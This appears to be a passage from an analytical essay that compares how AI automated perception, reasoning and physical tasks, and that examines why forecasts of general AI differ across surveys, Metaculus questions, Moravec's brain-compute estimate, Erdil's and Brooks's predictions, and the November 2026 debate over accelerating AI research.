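Moravec's paradox correctly puts arithmetic and chess early in the order of automation and the handling of household objects last. But it doesn't explain why machines learned to label images ten years before they did well in mathematics competitions, even though people differ far more in mathematics than in recognising everyday objects. Erdil can explain this exception by pointing to the huge supply of labelled photographs. Evolution and training data together therefore explain the order better than either does alone.

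Narayanan points out that computer vision was a standard example of Moravec's paradox until people stopped using it after the breakthrough of 2012 and 2013. They may have stopped too soon, because that breakthrough was in labelling images, and the leading models of November 2026 still did worse on simple questions about pictures than on mathematics.

### Which abilities progressed faster?

If "faster" means that scientists understand an ability better, perception is ahead, and the dates in the table are irrelevant. Moravec called the retina the best understood major circuit in the human nervous system. No comparable account exists of how people form a plan, and the success of machines has not produced one. McBurnett quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying of the Riemann hypothesis, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true".

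Whether machine perception or machine thought was closer to human level depends on the period. Until the early 2010s, narrow thought was clearly ahead, since machines played grandmaster chess more than twenty years before they matched a person at labelling photographs. From about 2015 to 2025, narrow perception was ahead of general reasoning, because machines could label images and transcribe speech about as well as skilled people, but none could reason at a professional level across many subjects. People who say that perception came first are mostly describing this decade.

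General reasoning overtook general perception and movement at the professional level in 2026. It may have moved ahead at lower levels as early as 2023, though GPT-4's scores of zero for seeing and hearing are weak evidence of that. General reasoning is also still incomplete. Claude Fable 5.2 fails on most projects in the Remote Labor Index, so it has not matched humans across ordinary desk work as image classifiers did on their single task.

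The record doesn't clearly show which abilities are improving faster, because the result depends on the measure, even within one ability. On *TasteVal*, the efficiency of leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, while their final scores on the same problems have doubled only every 14.6 months. Robots are also improving quickly, but nobody can convert their gains on Playground's benchmarks into a doubling of research efficiency. METR's time horizons do use a common unit, and up to early 2025 they grew much faster for mathematics contests than for self-driving.

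The choice of tasks affects the conclusion as much as the choice of measure does. Using dates from the same table, someone who lists only image labelling, speech transcription and research mathematics will conclude that perception came first, while someone who lists arithmetic, chess, research mathematics and handling household objects will conclude that thought did.

The table has the fault that Narayanan identified, because it lists famous challenges and leaves out tasks that were easy from the start. One of his examples of an easy task is measuring the brightness of a scene, which is a kind of perception. Photographers had light meters for this long before any computer played draughts. Adding enough tasks like that would put narrow perception first. It would not show that robots can do laundry, so comparisons between general abilities depend less on such additions than comparisons between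 narrow ones do.

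## What the gap means for forecasts of general AI

A forecast of AGI also depends on which tasks AGI must be able to do, even if nobody lists them. The forecast date should be later if those tasks include laundry than if they cover only desk work. But forecast dates also shift with how the question is worded and who is asked, and these effects can be larger than the effect of adding physical work.

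### Two dates for almost the same event

For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023. They asked 1,714 of them when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and 774 when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply. Both questions were about feasibility, not adoption.

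| | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 50% chance by, in the 2022 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task | 2027 | 2047 | 2060 |
| Every occupation | 2037 | 2116 | 2164 |

Both definitions include physical work. Since occupations consist of tasks, machines that can do every task should also be able to do every occupation. The date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, but it was 69 years later.

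Grace and colleagues do not know why the forecasts differ, but they suspect the framing of the questions. Before answering about all occupations, respondents estimated dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then thought of a job likely to be among the last automated. These questions may have reminded them of obstacles that the phrase "every task" does not bring to mind.

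The form of the question also affected the answers. Some respondents named the year in which the chance of AI doing "every task" would reach 50%, and their combined answer was 17 years away, around 2040. Others estimated the chance of the same event within fixed periods, such as 10, 20 and 50 years, and their combined answers put the 50% point 34 years away, around 2057.

### Newer surveys without physical work

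The Forecasting Research Institute regularly questions a panel of AI experts and superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives results from April and May. Its definition of AGI leaves out physical work and requires a commercial system to outperform 90% of the professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

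The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that happened, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Without that assumption, the dates would be later. For experts, a 50% overall chance requires a 62.5% conditional chance (0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5). They put the conditional chance at 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, so the overall chance reaches 50% roughly in the late 2050s.

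That is later than the 2023 survey's date of 2047, although the newer definition doesn't require robots and the panel had seen two and a half more years of progress. A different group, surveyed for AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, gave a median of 2030 for AI that beats people at every cognitive task. Neither this definition nor the panel's requires physical work, so physical work cannot explain the 20 years between the two forecasts. The definitions differ in other ways, but who was surveyed probably matters more.

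Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) similarly conclude that definitions explain some of the disagreement, but that people with similar training in the same organisation who look at the same data still disagree widely. Their report for the research organisation RAND, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, was drafted mainly by language models.

### Metaculus and the model car

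The forecasting site Metaculus runs two long-standing questions about AGI. The weaker one requires a single system to hold a convincing conversation, interpret ambiguous sentences, do well on a university entrance exam in mathematics and learn an old video game. The stronger one requires a system to answer expert questions in many subjects, solve programming problems, and direct a robot that assembles a model car from instructions. It also includes a Turing test. *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on the site Manifold, specifies that the test lasts two hours and lets participants send pictures and sound.

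The October 2025 figures below come from *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020), the page for the weaker question. The early 2026 figures come from the Longterm Wiki's saved copies, and the latest one comes from Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised*.

| Date of forecast | Weaker question | Stronger question | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
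| October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | June 2033 | 5 years 8 months |
| Early 2026 | 11 April 2028 | September 2032 | 4 years 5 months |
| December 2026 | – | 15 April 2030 | – |

The model car probably explains only part of the difference of about five years. Leading models should by now have little trouble with the exam and programming conditions, but two hours with a determined judge is much harder than the five-minute chats that GPT-4.5 passed. Nobody can say exactly how much the car explains without a separate forecast for it.

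Forecasters who answer the same question disagree by far more than this. In October 2025, the middle half of the forecasts for the stronger question ranged from October 2028 to June 2045, almost 17 years. A robot that builds model cars would meet one of the question's conditions, but most of the uncertainty must come from something other than that condition.

Even these detailed criteria leave room for argument. The software designer Andy Matuschak quotes a clause that requires a unified system, not one "cobbled together as a set of sub-systems specialized to tasks". It is unclear whether a language model that directs a separately trained controller for the robot's hands would qualify. Even a system that qualified might not be considered AGI. In a tiny Manifold market, *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, traders saw a 76% chance that the market's creator would not call the qualifying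 system AGI.

### From the retina to the brain

Some forecasters avoid opinion surveys and start from a part of the mind that scientists understand. In *When Will Computer Hardware Match the Human Brain?* (1998), Moravec refined his earlier estimate from the retina:

1. The retina sends about a million signals to the brain, each reporting an edge or a movement in a small patch of the image.
2. A robot vision program needed about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement.
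3. Doing this for a million patches, ten times a second, takes a billion instructions per second.
4. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina.
5. So matching the brain takes about 100 trillion (10¹⁴) instructions per second.

Moravec predicted that cheap machines would reach this speed in the 2020s, and he was about right. By late 2022, a $1,600 gaming graphics card could do nearly 10¹⁴ calculations per second, though a calculation is not quite the same unit as an instruction. His new figure for the brain is also at the lower end of the range Erdil later estimated.

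The most obvious weakness is the fourth step, which assumes that the rest of the brain does as much computing for its size as the retina. But even if Moravec's total was 100 times too low, the error would delay the forecast date by only ten years, assuming that the computing power a given sum can buy doubles every 18 months.

The forecast of human-like machines depends much more on an assumption outside the calculation, that good enough programs would follow once the hardware was available. Moravec had evidence for this, since AI had tended to improve when researchers got faster computers. Neural networks later succeeded for the same reason. But hardware has not been enough for every task. Leading AI systems still cannot reliably load a dishwasher, even though Erdil estimates that training them already takes more than the 10²³ to 10²⁵ calculations a brain performs in its first 30 years.

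The retina was also an unusually favourable place to start, because Moravec knew what both it and a vision program were supposed to do and so could compare them. Nobody could say what a matching program for making plans should do, which is the difficulty Fodor described. The comparison gave Moravec a rough estimate of how much computing power matches a given amount of brain tissue, but no information about how to write programs for the brain's other abilities.

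### The first-step fallacy

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who criticised AI for decades, used the term "first-step fallacy" for the related mistake of treating any success, however narrow, as progress along a continuous path to general intelligence. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. Mitchell's *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021) lists the belief that narrow and general intelligence lie on one continuum as the first of four fallacies behind overconfident predictions.

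Deep Blue fits the comparison well, because its makers could have improved its chess indefinitely without teaching it draughts. But language models are a serious counterexample, because getting better at the single task of predicting text also made them better at translation, programming and arithmetic.

One way to tell whether an advance is a step toward general AI is to check whether improvement at one task brings improvement at others without separate work. Language models pass this test, at least for tasks that involve text, but Deep Blue does not. A system can fail the test even though its training method works for other tasks. The ImageNet networks could only label pictures, but language models are trained with much the same procedure for correcting weights.

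Mitchell and Dreyfus are still right that forecasters cannot tell from one real advance toward general AI how many more are needed, or whether the same method can produce them. For example, models got better at predicting text without learning to count mugs reliably.

### Erdil's predictions after two years

In December 2024 Erdil used the theory about evolution and training data to predict which work AI would automate first. He expected software and the reasoning parts of research to come early, and jobs that need skilled hands, such as plumbing, surgery and car repair, to come late. He distinguished these from jobs such as teaching and pharmacy, which require people to be present but need little dexterity.

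Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" more than 26% of its AI research and development work as of August, up from under 1% in February (cited in Patel, 2026, *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*). On METR's software tests, the length of task that the best model completes 80% of the time rose from 1.5 hours to 3.1 hours between April 20 and May 8, 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute.

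| Prediction | Evidence by December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning in mathematics and research comes early | Solution of the Navier–Stokes problem; Claude's share of Anthropic's research work | Right |
| Software engineering comes early | METR's longer tasks | Right, though automation is partial |
| Art without physical skill comes early | Audio, images and writing were among the first successes on the Remote Labor Index | Probably right |
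| AI makes senior managers more productive without replacing them | Little direct evidence | Too early to say |
| Plumbing, surgery and car repair come late | Robots still fail at many simpler household tasks | Right so far |

This is a good record, and the order was less obvious than it looks now. Respondents to the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues expected AI to be able to do all but six of 39 specific tasks within ten years. The exceptions included installing the wiring in a house and solving a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics. A year later, Erdil separated physical tasks from mathematical ones, and in 2026 AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven.

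But Erdil predicted the order of automation without giving dates, so he could be right whether it took three years or thirty. Part of that order was already visible by the end of 2024, when reasoning models were improving quickly at mathematics and programming. The results do not show that evolution explains the order, since someone who looked only at training data and automatic scoring would also have predicted that software would be automated before plumbing.

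### Brooks's dated predictions

Brooks took more care over dates. On January 1, 2018, he published predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel, and promised to review them every year until 2050. For many of them, he gave a "no earlier than" year. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) judged that his predictions had held up well but were "a little too optimistic".

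Brooks predicted that the next big thing in AI would arrive no earlier than 2023, and that someone had already published the key idea. Both parts came true when language models, which use a design from a 2017 paper, became famous in 2023. But Brooks admits he had no idea it would be language models and was lucky with the date. A "no earlier than" prediction fails only if something happens too soon, so a long run of successes shows that the predictor avoided hype, but not that they could predict when something would happen.

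Brooks added a category for events that only seem to have happened. His main example is the driverless taxi. During a power cut in San Francisco on December 20, 2025, Waymo's taxis came to more than 7,000 dark traffic lights. They handled many without help but sometimes sent requests for a remote worker to confirm what to do. So many requests came in at once that waiting cars blocked junctions. Whether these taxis count as self-driving depends on how much human help the definition allows.

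Brooks's newer prediction about robots will be harder to score: "Deployable dexterity will remain pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036." By his account, robots could improve enormously and still be pathetic. Results from 2026 are consistent with the prediction, such as Google DeepMind's robot screwing in a light bulb 36% of the time. But his complaint in January that humanoid robots had shown no practical work already looks dated, because by November they were packing brackets on Mercedes-Benz production lines, though only in a trial.

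### The disagreement of November 2026

In November, several forecasters moved their dates much earlier, mainly because of a study by METR, whose researchers had spent three months inside Anthropic. The researchers estimated that the company was progressing about twice as fast as in the past, and that AI had caused most of the speedup.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027. They define this as the point at which a company would prefer AI researchers alone to the best human team without AI. They also see a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. METR's estimate surprised them. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of such a large acceleration by November below 4%. An error that large is a reason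 both to change the forecast date and to trust the forecasting model less.

Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, would have said earlier in the year that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. His main reasons are the acceleration of AI research and rapid progress in mathematics, where AI went from struggling with school competitions in 2024 to solving the Navier–Stokes problem in 2026.

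The philosopher Toby Ord objects that AI can prove theorems but has shown little ability to ask profound new questions. Patel replies that this matters less in AI research, because companies want methods that work and can do without new theory. This is a good answer for AI research, but it does not show that the same progress will spread to medicine, law or plumbing.

In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argues against Lifland and colleagues that although METR measured how much AI speeds up AI research, faster AI research might still run into a shortage of data in other fields. This objection is a modern form of the first-step problem, and it also fits the explanation that machines learn fastest where a program can score the answers. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the forecast with Lifland, expects automated researchers to remove the need for so much data, but nobody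 has tested this yet.

Erdil and Kokotajlo debated the question in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, the title of a podcast episode with him and his colleague Tamay Besiroglu, implies a much later date but does not define AGI. Erdil and Kokotajlo mainly disagree about how likely a "software-only singularity" is, in which AI improves itself many times over without more computer chips or new real-world data. Erdil gives it a 10% to 20% chance within three years, and Kokotajlo more than 50%.

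Their difference is the easiest to interpret, because they are talking about the same event and it requires no robots. Other gaps mix several causes:

| Forecasts | Main source of the difference |
|---|---|
| 2047 for every task, 2116 for every occupation | Wording, since both include physical work |
| The weaker and stronger Metaculus questions | Definition: the model car and a longer Turing test |
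| 2030 in the AI Futures Project's survey, 2050 in the expert panel | Probably the pace of research, as judged by different people |
| Patel's 2030, Erdil's 2040 | Both physical work and the pace of research |
| Kokotajlo's 50% or more, Erdil's 10% to 20% | The pace of research |

Patel's date is for expertise, while Erdil's is for automation. An AI could know more about plumbing than any plumber without being able to fit a pipe, so Patel could be right about 2030 even if plumbers still had work in 2039. But Erdil expects AI to control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed in 2027, so he is not especially pessimistic about robots. Much of the ten-year gap must therefore come from his doubts about the software-only singularity.

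In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) also rejects as "totally wrong" the idea that current models are good enough to automate office work, and says that they still lack basic abilities to learn on the job. His early date depends on automated researchers fixing this, so it is more a forecast about the pace of research than a claim that AGI is nearly here.

### Questions that people can score

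The investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report 2026* ends its list of predictions with "AGI 2027". Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, points out that the prediction doesn't define AGI, so nobody can say how to score it a year later. The missing definition matters because Benaich does score his old predictions. Of last year's ten, he counted two as right, five as partly right and three as wrong.

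One solution is to ask about something that people already measure. For example, one question from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel is when self-driving cars will make 20% of American ride-hailing trips (Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). A comment on *Update to Samotsvety AGI timelines* recommends a broader question by Matthew Barnett: in what year will the world's energy use first be more than 30% above its previous annual record? This measure would register an economic transformation by AI even if people never agreed on what to call the cause, though a cheap new source of energy could also raise energy use that much.

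Letting a panel decide whether AGI has arrived doesn't settle the dispute, because the panelists then have it among themselves, and it can confuse readers. In an early survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked what share of its panel would eventually choose each of three scenarios as the best match for reality. According to a discussion of the institute's *Introducing LEAP*, it first presented the answers as probabilities and later corrected this. If everyone is sure that 30% of the panel will choose rapid progress, the average answer is 30%, even though everyone is sure that the majority will not choose it.

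A precise question about tasks avoids both problems. The institute's panel also forecast when AI would complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time on METR's tests. The median forecast was 2030 for experts, 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public, and METR's results will show which group was closest. But engineers can train a system for any known set of tasks, so success on these tests might reveal little about how general the system is.

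An organiser who wants to measure generality could choose the tasks after the systems have been submitted. Suppose the question is whether, on December 1, 2029, any robot will complete at least 80 of 100 household tasks in homes it has never entered. The organiser would announce the time limit, the maximum cost, the judges and a ban on remote control in advance. Once the makers had handed over their robots, the organiser would draw the 100 tasks by lot from a list of thousands and add a few that volunteers had invented that week. A second question could apply the same rules to desk work, so that failure at housework would not hide success at desk work. Forecasters should answer each question in two ways, by naming a year and by giving probabilities for fixed years, because the choice of format alone moved the 2023 survey's answer by 17 years.
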